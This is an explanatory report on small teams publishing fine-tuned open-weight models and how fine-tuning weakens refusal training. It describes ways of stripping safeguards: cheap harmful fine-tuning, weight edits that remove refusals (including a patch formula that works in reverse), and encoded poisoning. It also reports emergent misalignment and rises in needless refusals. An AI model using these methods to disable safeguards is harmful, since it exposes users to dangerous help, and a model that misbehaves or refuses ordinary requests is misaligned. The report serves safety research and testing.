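# How small teams that publish fine-tuned versions of open AI models decide what to release, and what they are responsible for

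## Who publishes modified versions of other people's models, and how is it done?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its license may limit what they can do with it afterwards. Alibaba, Meta, Google and many smaller organisations publish such models, and other people modify them and publish the results. Most of this publishing happens on Hugging Face, a model hub (a website that hosts models for download). Civitai, known mainly for image models, is another. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), chief executive of NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy the hub, reports that it has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models.

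The base model is the model someone starts from, and the base developer is the organisation that trained and released it. A derivative is a changed version of the base model, and the modifier is whoever makes and publishes it.

Suppose two people run a startup selling booking software to small hotels. They have answered mostly the same questions for three years and kept 5,000 of the conversations. They download an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, train it further on those conversations until it answers roughly as they would, and upload it to Hugging Face.

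### What the startup changes

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Eight billion weights at two bytes each make a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

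The base developer sets the model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much else. If a user asks how to cancel a booking, it may reply with three similar questions, as a web page of customer queries would. Instruction training then uses requests paired with good answers to teach the model to answer questions. Refusal training adds examples or ratings that favour declining harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon.

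A model's safeguards are refusal training and filters. A filter is a separate program that screens what goes in or comes out, and anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave it off. Refusals are stored in the same 8 billion weights as everything else the model can do. Some developers use "base model" only for a model that has just been pretrained, but on a hub the term means whatever model the modifier started from. The startup's base model has already been through all three stages.

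Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write it down compactly. Take the existing weights θ as the starting point, and a set of examples, each with an input x (here the hotel's message) and a target y (the reply the founders sent). Then adjust θ to make this sum as small as possible:

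−Σ log p_θ(y | x)

A token in the reply adds 4.6 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1%, but only 0.7 if the model gave it 50%, so adjusting the model to lower the sum makes the founders' wording more likely. The sum includes only the startup's examples, so it doesn't measure how the model answers anything else.

The base developer's training run takes far more computation than the startup's fine-tuning. Researchers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate about six per parameter per token. If the base developer used 15 trillion tokens, its training run took around 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The startup's conversations, at 1,000 tokens each and three passes through the set, come to 15 million tokens and 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth as much. One data-centre chip can do that in a couple of hours. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation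 Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the main attraction of downloadable weights, since people can add abilities to a model "without the prohibitive expense of pretraining".

Memory is the harder constraint. To adjust all 8 billion weights, the usual software stores several extra numbers for each one, which takes well over 100 gigabytes in total. An adapter avoids this. In the common LoRA (low-rank adaptation) method, the modifier freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction. The weights come in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA uses W + BA in its place, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Chan and colleagues recount that LoRA's inventors cut the number of trained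 parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by four orders of magnitude with little or no loss in performance. The startup can publish only the small file of corrections, for others to load on top of the base model, or add the corrections to the weights and publish the whole model.

Modifiers have other methods too, and they differ in what they need and what they leave behind:

- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, with no further training. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who joined a model fine-tuned on a language to one fine-tuned on a task, and got a model that could do the task in that language.
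- **Quantising** stores each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight in place of 16, the startup's file shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4, and the quantised copy runs on an ordinary laptop. The aim is to keep the behaviour as it was.
- **Distilling** trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. If the founders had only 500 conversations, they might have a bigger model write the rest. Their derivative would then owe part of its behaviour to a model whose weights it does not contain. In 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether this improves a small model's substance or mostly its manner.

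A modifier can also edit weights directly, by calculation and without any training examples. People do this chiefly to remove refusals.

### What goes onto the hub

The startup uploads its product, which is either the model's weights or an adapter, along with a model card, a license tag and a tag that names the base model. The model card is the page that visitors read. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), researchers introduced the format to describe a model's intended use, performance and limitations, and it later became a common convention on Hugging Face. The founders choose the license tag from a list or write their own.

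The base developer may also have attached conditions. Meta released its Llama models under a license that permits commercial use. The license also requires attribution and includes a use policy, a list of forbidden uses, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). Some developers keep such a policy outside the license. The base developer or the startup can also turn on gating, a hub setting that makes people log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they download.

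Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* uses this to distinguish open weights from open source, and argues that without the data and code, the base developer's choices become everyone else's defaults. The founders know what is in their own 5,000 conversations, but they mostly have to take the base model's earlier training data on trust.

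The tag that names a model's base links millions of separate uploads into family trees. Each derivative points to its parent, which may point to a parent of its own, and so on back to a pretrained model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of nearly two million models, traces one such tree from IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of Granite's eighteen direct children, thirteen were quantised copies with no descendants and five were fine-tuned models, two of which led to all the later generations. A merged model has at least two parents, so merges turn the tree into a network.

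The tag is optional, modifiers fill it in themselves, and Ogawa and colleagues note that nobody verifies it. A parent model can go unrecorded by accident, because someone forgot to enter it or was careless when re-uploading a model. As a partial remedy, they offer a method that infers the parent from the probabilities that each model gives to sample texts. It picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about one time in six for guessing. But the method had access to the examples used in fine-tuning, and the researchers tested it on small family trees of models that they had made themselves.

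Counts of derivatives are correspondingly imprecise. In its spring *State of Open Source* report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

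### The people who do it, and why

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted 505,277 active language models on Hugging Face at the end of 2025, from 90,351 contributors, an average of between five and six each. They then surveyed 50 of the publishers. Most (64%) released one to five models a year; 60% described themselves as people who integrate models into other systems and 54% as researchers, and some were both. They had invited about 700 publishers, all with public email addresses, so the 50 who answered are probably easier to find and more talkative than the average uploader.

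*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' share of model downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, just behind individuals without an affiliation at 38.7%. Volunteer communities had 9.6%, universities 9.2% and non-profits 5.4%. These figures include base models, and because they count downloads, they barely reflect publishers whose models are rarely downloaded. Many publishers are in that position, since about half of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads, by Hugging Face's count.

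Startups like the one in the example usually have a product to sell and publish a model alongside it. Academic groups publish what they built for a paper so that others can check or extend the work. Hobbyists work alone or in loose online communities, often on image styles or role-play. Contractors fine-tune a model for a client, which may publish the result under its own name. Ogawa and colleagues note that the client may have access to the finished model only through an online interface, so it can't see the training or easily confirm that the contractor started from the agreed base model.

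Redistributors are less familiar to outsiders and reach more people than any of these. They convert other people's models, mostly into quantised copies, and upload the copies without meaning to change how the models behave. Longpre and colleagues found that one such account, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew wide attention that year, received 9.6%. Many people who run a well-known model have therefore never used the file its developer released. If the hotel model becomes popular, somebody will probably convert and upload it too, and the copy will have its own page and model card.

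The founders fine-tune mainly for the usual reason, which is that they need a model for a narrow task. A small model trained for one job can do it nearly as well as a much larger general model, and it costs less to run. Privacy is another reason, because a hotel that runs the model on its own computer does not send its guests' names to an outside company. Adopters also like not depending on a single vendor. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, lists trust and the low cost of entry among the reasons many people outside Silicon Valley start from an open model by default.

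Another common motive is to support more languages. No base developer is going to make a separate version for each of several hundred languages, and Chan and colleagues expected volunteer groups to do that work as fine-tuning got cheaper. They also stressed the value of fine-tuning for research, since some experiments on how language models learn require retraining one.

Reputation is part of the reason people publish their models instead of keeping them private. A popular model draws attention to whoever made it, and individual users ranked fourth among the sources of new trending models in Hugging Face's spring report. Most uploads reach almost nobody, but uploading takes little effort.

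Some modifiers want fewer refusals. The founders may want somewhat fewer themselves if the base model keeps declining to explain how a night porter opens a guest's jammed door because the question resembles one a burglar might ask. Other modifiers go further and deliberately remove a model's refusals, producing what are called uncensored models.

### Four parties to one answer

Suppose a hotel downloads the support model and puts it on its website, and the model gives a guest dangerous advice. Four parties contributed to that answer. The base developer trained the model to do nearly everything it can do, including refuse requests, but doesn't know about the hotel. The modifier, our two founders, chose the training conversations, ran the fine-tuning and wrote the model card, without having seen the base model's training data. The hub stored the file and let anyone download it, but may never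 have run the model. The user, in this case the hotel, decided to offer the model to guests and is the only one of the four that can read what it tells them.

Developers are unsure even how to divide the work of documenting a model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms for *Navigating Uncertainties*, and found no clear norms about which party should describe a model's biases, its intended uses or its risks in a particular setting.

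## What does fine-tuning do to the safety of the base model?

The hotel startup's base model refuses to help with burglary or bomb-making, but it may stop refusing after fine-tuning, even though none of the founders' 5,000 conversations mentions either subject. In some experiments, a hundred harmless examples were enough to make a model comply with most harmful requests. Sometimes the refusals survive intact, and a few published derivatives refuse more harmful requests than their base model did.

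### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals, but only to fit the founders' replies. An adjustment that improves an answer about late check-out can therefore change how the model answers a question about explosives, and the training set has no examples that would correct that change.

Some calculus shows when this does damage. Let R be the model's loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, calculated like the sum in the previous section. If a training step moves the weights by a small amount Δ, then R changes by about

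∇R · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇R is the slope of R at the current weights and H is its curvature. The base developer has already trained the model to refuse, so the slope is close to zero and the first term hardly matters. The second term depends on the direction in which the weights move. In most directions the curvature is slight and the weights can move a long way before the model stops refusing, but in a few the curvature is high and a short step is enough. Nothing in the hotel conversations shows which directions those are.

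In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated this curvature from the slopes of individual examples. In the model they started from, the steepest direction accounted for an average of 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. They then took models that refused nearly every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, the models answered up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

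Fine-tuning left the ability to refuse in the model's weights. When Guo and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate layers into words, refusal words still grew stronger in the later layers, but words that open a compliant answer rose earlier and further. Training on a few examples of refusals restored the old behaviour. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without any training. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but fine-tuning disrupts the final steps between that distinction and the reply.

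In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and end. To define a harmful and a safe direction of change in the weights, they trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions and answers. Its weights kept drifting in the harmful direction and hardly moved in the safe one. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed.

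Fine-tuning can change a model somewhat before its safety training fails, but the failure then comes quickly. It is hard to say how much change a model can tolerate. Guo and colleagues saw safety collapse after 100 examples, but they had done the refusal training on their main test model themselves, and a large developer's training may last longer. Adapters seem to help at first. In the same experiments, an adapter method called LoRA limited the early loss of safety but protected less as the amount of data grew.

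Researchers disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which He and colleagues picked out harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the model, and found that training on them weakened safety. But Guo and colleagues found similar damage from the examples that conflicted most with refusals, those that conflicted least and a random selection. Both findings can hold if the worst examples do more harm but ordinary ones still do enough to weaken safety. In that case, removing odd-looking conversations would give the founders little protection.

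In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own answers to the questions in two public instruction sets, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its compliance with harmful requests rose far less than after training on the original answers. This fits the account above, because a model already gives its own wording a high probability, so training on it should change the weights very little. The founders' replies, by contrast, are used because they are new to the model.

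### Ten examples for twenty cents

Much of this research follows up *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service without access to its weights. The team tested each model with 330 harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with helpful answers cost less than $0.20 and made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing explicitly harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, also removed most of its refusals. Ordinary public instruction datasets reduced refusals too, but by less.

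The twenty-cent figure is about attackers. The founders are in the same position as a developer in another of the paper's examples, who makes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the base model's safeguards, and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened them.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its refusal training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. Qi returned to the question with co-authors in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). The fine-tuned model had answered requests for bomb instructions and malware, although they had never trained it on those tasks. They concluded that fine-tuning had removed the safeguards on behaviour the model was already capable of. The later evidence that refusals return after a few examples supports this explanation better than it supports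 forgetting.

Other teams repeated the result on other models. Among the cases Fraser and colleagues list, fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-4, and fine-tuning on a set of school maths problems weakened those of Llama-2-7b-chat.

Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four newer models on harmless tasks with answers that a program could check. For each task, they kept the version that performed best on it, as a practitioner would, and gave it 1,840 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier marked as harmful.

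| Model | Before | School maths | Science reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The share of harmful answers rose in eleven of the sixteen cases, mostly by less than two points. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the prompts, and training on three of the four tasks made it much safer. The two large increases, in Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, are probably artefacts. Those models had learned to answer with a single letter, even when the prompt was harmful, and Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe.

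In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then rarer. They have no explanation yet for this recovery, which differs from Wang and colleagues' finding that their model got worse as training went on.

### How far to trust a safety score

The random seed that the training software starts from can also affect a fine-tuned model's safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction sets, repeating each run five times and changing only the seed. Including versions saved during training, they had 150 models to test. After four passes through Dolly, one of the instruction sets, a Llama model with one billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, on a scale where 1 means that it complied with every harmful prompt.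 A team that trained only once could have reported either score. Scores also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly and its responses were generated with some randomness, as chatbot responses normally are.

Fraser and colleagues describe both base models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the pretrained versions. If they used the pretrained versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the rise in harmful answers came from learning to answer questions at all. The finding that results varied between runs would hold whichever versions they used.

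Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the tests also disagree with one another. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Results also depend on the judge. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained on a general instruction dataset, one judge recorded rising compliance with harmful prompts, while another recorded fewer harmful answers. Both may be right, because a model can comply with a harmful prompt without producing a harmful answer. For example, when asked for insults to use on a relative, one of Fraser and colleagues' models produced a mild remark about the economy.

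Vishnubhotla and colleagues want researchers to choose training settings by how well the model does its job, then measure safety at those settings and check that the answers make sense. Otherwise, a safety method can look good because it undid the fine-tuning. They tested SafeLoRA, which keeps an adapter's changes close to the direction in which the base developer's own instruction and safety training moved the weights. On school maths, Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary adapter had 68% accuracy and gave 6.9% harmful answers. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers to 2.5% but also lowered accuracy to 50%. Another version is a fairer comparison because it kept the 68% accuracy, and it still cut harmful answers to 3.2%. On science reasoning, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than the ordinary adapter.

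### What happened to published derivatives

All these researchers made their own derivatives. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, also tested derivatives that people were downloading from Hugging Face. They measured toxicity, meaning abusive language about groups of people, not help with harmful requests. They first fine-tuned six small instruction-trained models on the Dolly dataset, and five became more toxic. Google's Gemma-2-2B, for instance, went from 0.6% toxic answers to 6.0% over 2,400 prompts.

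Then they tested two popular derivatives of each model. Eight of the twelve were more toxic than their base model and four were less toxic. Six changed by less than half a percentage point, and the other six all increased by more than that. A customer-support model, the closest in the sample to the hotel startup's, went from 1.1% to 2.4%. A Gemma derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals hardly changed. None of the twelve came with safety test results.

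A more thorough audit, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026), began with the four base models of one to two billion parameters that had the most fine-tuned derivatives on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain words about training or safety. A language model then checked whether each card documented the task, the method, the training data and anything related to safety. Only 147 documented anything related to safety. From the better-documented models, Han and Takahashi chose a varied set by hand, including some that their makers had meant to be unsafe. This gave them eight models to compare with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, four to compare with Qwen3-1.7B, and four from each of two larger families. Because they chose the models for variety, their averages are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole.

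They scored every model from 0 to 100 on four axes, with higher always better:

- safety, or resistance to harmful requests (five benchmarks)
- cyber misuse, or resistance to helping with attacks on computers (five)
- excessive refusal, or willingness to answer harmless questions that sound harmful (three)
- general knowledge and reasoning (two)

The fifteen benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts in total. About 60% were used to build a repair patch, and the scores come from the other 40%.

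In the audit, the Llama family lost an average of 4.9 points on safety and 4.8 on cyber misuse, but the individual results look quite different from those averages. In the table, a minus sign means the model scored worse than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the last column shows how far its weights differ from that model's in one middle layer.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Weight difference |
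|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | pretrained model | −17.5 | −34.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling other software | −5.7 | +4.3 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct | programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP_Agent | assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | deliberate removal of refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | 3.4% |
| APIGen-FC | calling other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | 0.9% |
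| Vikhr-Instruct | step-by-step answers | +6.2 | +11.6 | 2.4% |

The first row shows Meta's original model, from before instruction training, so it is not a derivative of the instruction-trained model. Han and Takahashi count it among the eight because they also wanted to see whether their patch would work on it. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points on safety and 0.6 on cyber misuse.

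Even that may be too high. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct differ from the instruction-trained model by 18.3%, exactly as much as the pretrained model does, while the other five differ by less than 4%. The first two were probably built from the pretrained model, so they had no refusal training to lose. That would explain why Aegis-SFT-DPO came second to last even though it was trained on a content-safety dataset. On average, the other five lost 0.9 points on safety and gained 5.6 on cyber misuse. A team's choice between Meta's two versions, whose names differ by a single word, may matter more than anything in its fine-tuning data.

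In the Qwen3-1.7B family, the average safety score rose by 0.7 points, but the programming model lost 13.5 points and the tool-use model gained 18.5. The tool-use model also scored 29.7 points worse on excessive refusal, so its safety gain came largely from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. All four Qwen derivatives got worse on excessive refusal, by 20.1 points on average, which the safety score alone would not have shown.

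The larger families were just as uneven. A programming model based on Llama-3.1-8B lost 13.3 points on safety and 14.9 on cyber misuse. An uncensored model from the same family scored 3.8 points higher on safety than the model it came from, which is hard to take at face value. Han and Takahashi ran every model under a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have raised some of their safety scores. Among the small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general ability, and most of its derivatives did worse, so some of their answers may be too muddled for a judge to classify.

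### Repairing a derivative without retraining it

Han and Takahashi's main aim was a patch for such models. It builds on earlier findings that refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the instruction-trained model, average the activations for each group and take the difference. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction v. They then change a weight matrix W by

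ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

For any input, the patch multiplies the part of W's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the version featured most for the small models, each layer has its own v and λ is 0.2, so that part grows by a fifth. The patch takes a minute or two to compute on one older data-centre chip and can be applied to every derivative in the family. With a negative λ, the same formula weakens refusals, which is one way people make uncensored models.

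On the Llama family, the patch raised the safety score by an average of 8.5 points, to above the instruction-trained model's score. It also improved the cyber misuse score by 2.9 points but worsened the excessive refusal score by 2.1. Across all four axes, it recovered about 55% of the average loss, though three of the eight Llama models came out worse overall. In the small Qwen family, it recovered 36%, with gains of 3.5 points on safety and 9.0 on cyber misuse. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the safety score improved by 5.6 points, but the excessive refusal score worsened by 7.6.

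The gains also depend heavily on the judge. Three language models voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the patched models' answers. Han and Takahashi recounted the votes one judge at a time, leaving out a few models. The Llama family's safety gain was 12.1 points under one judge and −0.1 under each of the other two. The small Qwen family lost 22.0 points under one judge. The same judges also scored the unpatched derivatives, so a difference of two or three points between any two models in this audit means very little.

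### When the examples teach something bad

In all these cases, refusals weaken as a side effect. The content of the training data can also cause harm. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment.

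Testing a model with harmful requests shows whether it still refuses them, but emergent misalignment can appear in responses to questions a model should answer. Filtering the training data for dangerous topics would not have caught the problem either, because the fault was in the quality of the code. A milder fault, such as a few hundred replies in which hotel staff dodge questions about fees, may or may not have a similar effect.

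Reading the examples is not a complete defence either. *Safety Offset Learning* mentions work by Cloud and colleagues in which a model picked up behavioural traits from training data that seemed unrelated to them. This is a possible risk when one model writes another's training examples. The paper also describes an attack that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent. The founders wrote their own 5,000 replies, so they face less risk than a team that downloads a training set from a stranger.

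### What a modifier may assume

The base developer's published safety results describe the model before the founders fine-tuned it. Their version may be nearly as safe, since the audited derivatives that probably started from the instruction-trained Llama lost little on average. But two programming models in the same audit lost more than 13 points each, so the average is weak evidence about any one model.

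The developer of an open model won't catch safety problems that a small team introduces by fine-tuning it. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model gave fewer harmful answers afterwards, and they suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the process. A model that a team downloads and trains on a rented chip doesn't get those safeguards.

Some precautions take little work. The founders can start from the instruction-trained version. They can mix some refusals into their training conversations, since Guo and colleagues needed only a few to bring the behaviour back. They can then check that the model hasn't begun to refuse ordinary requests from guests. They can also test the base model and the derivative with the same prompts, settings and judge, because scores from different set-ups are barely comparable. If they do none of this, to be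 accurate they would have to write on the model card that the base model had refusal training and that nobody has checked how much of it is left.

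## Which tests do small publishers run, and which could they run?

Most small publishers report no safety tests in their model cards, so an outsider can't tell whether they ran any. The hotel founders could run a useful set of tests with about ten dollars' worth of computing and ten hours of reading, so the price of computing doesn't explain the missing results.

### What the cards record

For *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues scanned the 700,072 models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. They excluded gated models and any that didn't look ready to use, which left 456,545. They then checked each remaining model's card for two sections of the hub's standard template, one for evaluation results and one for bias, risks and limitations. Some training software creates cards automatically and fills these sections with phrases such as "More information needed",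 so the team deleted that text before counting. Only 15.9% of the models had any evaluation results on their cards, and 2.2% had anything on bias, risks or limitations.

Neither figure measures safety testing. An evaluation section may report only accuracy on maths problems, and a risks section may contain one sentence of caution that isn't based on any test.

To find out whether people who test also disclose risks, Chakraborti and colleagues narrowed the sample to models whose size and training data were public. The paper's summary gives 7,902 such models, but this is probably a typo for 7,092, the number in its tables, which fits the rest of the paper. In this group, 23.2% of cards reported an evaluation and 7.9% described risks. After adjusting for model size, popularity, team size and other traits, the odds of a risk description were 149% higher for cards that reported an evaluation.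 Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rises by less than 149%. For example, if a model's card had a 6% chance of describing risks without an evaluation, a similar model's card with one would have about a 14% chance.

Testing and reporting risks probably go together because a few conscientious publishers fill in the whole template and most don't. That seems more likely than testing making people notice risks, because the strongest predictor in the same analysis was whether the card gave the carbon emissions from training. Giving that figure multiplied the odds by almost nine, though it has no bearing on whether a model gives harmful answers.

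Chakraborti and colleagues then looked at 789 of these models that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking based on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among these entrants, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds that the model's card described risks. The researchers suspect that competing on accuracy draws attention away from everything else. Overall, 8.7% of the entrants' cards described risks, slightly more than in the full sample, so the poor record is found at the top of the ranking. Only about 69 cards described risks, a small number for a statistical model with two dozen predictors, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

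Popular models were much better documented in a newer count. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hub in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety content. Within the 500, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered. The developer mattered more, and Meta's and Google's cards covered more than Alibaba's.

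That sample mixes base models with derivatives, and the 75.2% figure is based on keyword matches. Chae and colleagues searched for terms in twelve risk categories, and some of the terms are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and "availability" counts towards information security. If the founders wrote that their model answers questions about room availability, their card would count as addressing information security. Chae and colleagues also criticize the safety sections, writing that many only warn that a model may produce harmful content and give no test method or observed failure.

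Of two other counts, one is higher and one is lower. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to convert model pages into machine-readable inventories and looked for a field on safety risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards and describes many of their safety evaluations as superficial. The audit by Han and Takahashi has the best figures for derivatives alone.

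| Count | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready to use | text in the risks section | 2.2% |
| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 derivatives of small models | a note on safety aims or measures | 5.5% |
| Han and Takahashi | 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B | a note on safety aims or measures | 9.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | a safety-risk field | 9.8% |
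| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 of varied types | some safety evaluation | about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | any word on a list | 75.2% |

The share rises as the samples get more selective and the counting gets looser. Even the 5.5% and 9.7% overstate how many modifiers run tests, because a card announcing that refusals were removed also counts as having a safety note. Nobody seems to have counted tests of derivatives directly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) surveys the tests that developers and outsiders report, but it leaves out models fine-tuned for particular uses.

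### Why tests go unrun or unreported

Fourteen of the 17 developers Tang and colleagues interviewed do fine-tuning, so their answers are fairly close to what the founders' peers would say. Some doubted that guidelines for responsible AI apply to open projects. People in these communities are used to short notes and to asking a model's maker questions on a chat server. One developer's team had tried to provoke its own model into offensive answers and had written a section on the results. Users told him the section was good but unnecessary.

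Other developers doubted that the important properties can be measured. One said he would pick whatever was "the easiest and most quantifiable to document", and thought toxicity depended too much on culture to try measuring it. Another reported a test of bias in images of faces because it was easy to add to his code and other teams used it. He didn't test for invented facts because he rarely saw companies report on them. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have ways to measure toxicity across cultures, so these developers may just be unfamiliar with the tests they call infeasible.

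A developer of story-writing models had a better reason to leave standard scores off his model card. No benchmark for storytelling existed, and maths tests don't measure it. He gave the old and new versions of his model the same prompt and compared the answers. This is a sound way to test any derivative model, and the founders can do it too.

The fine-tuners mostly expected someone else to deal with inherited risks. One accepted that his model might treat men and women differently but didn't report it, because the training data was public and other people might be checking. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card. According to the most thorough card in the study, inherited limitations were hard to trace because knowledge of the base model's composition was limited.

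A team that fine-tunes a model can measure how its version behaves, even if it has never seen the pretraining data and so can't say where a bias came from. Users need to know how the model behaves more than they need to know the bias's origin.

Commercial interest affects testing too. An employee of a startup that makes compact models said the company tests extensively for paying customers, whose intended use is known. For its open models, it runs standard benchmarks and tells downloaders to check the quality themselves. He believed that tests for bias and invented facts existed, but his company put efficiency first. Developers with an ethics team wrote much fuller risk sections. An academic developer said that without such a team, the people building a model don't know where to start.

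All 17 participants volunteered for a study about documentation, so the average uploader probably does less. In the larger survey by Ajibode and colleagues, publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity for incomplete model cards. Demand for benchmark results is also weak, as only 22% of the publishers and 26% of the users surveyed called them critical when choosing a model.

### A test plan for the hotel model

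In their template for safety cards, Chae and colleagues ask modifiers to compare the derivative with its base model and to spot-check a few safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. The founders can go further by giving 870 prompts to both models, for a total of 1,740 answers.

| Test | Prompts | Where they come from | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 320 | HarmBench, a public set | answers that help |
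| Needless refusals | 250 | 200 from a public set, 50 of their own | refusals of harmless requests |
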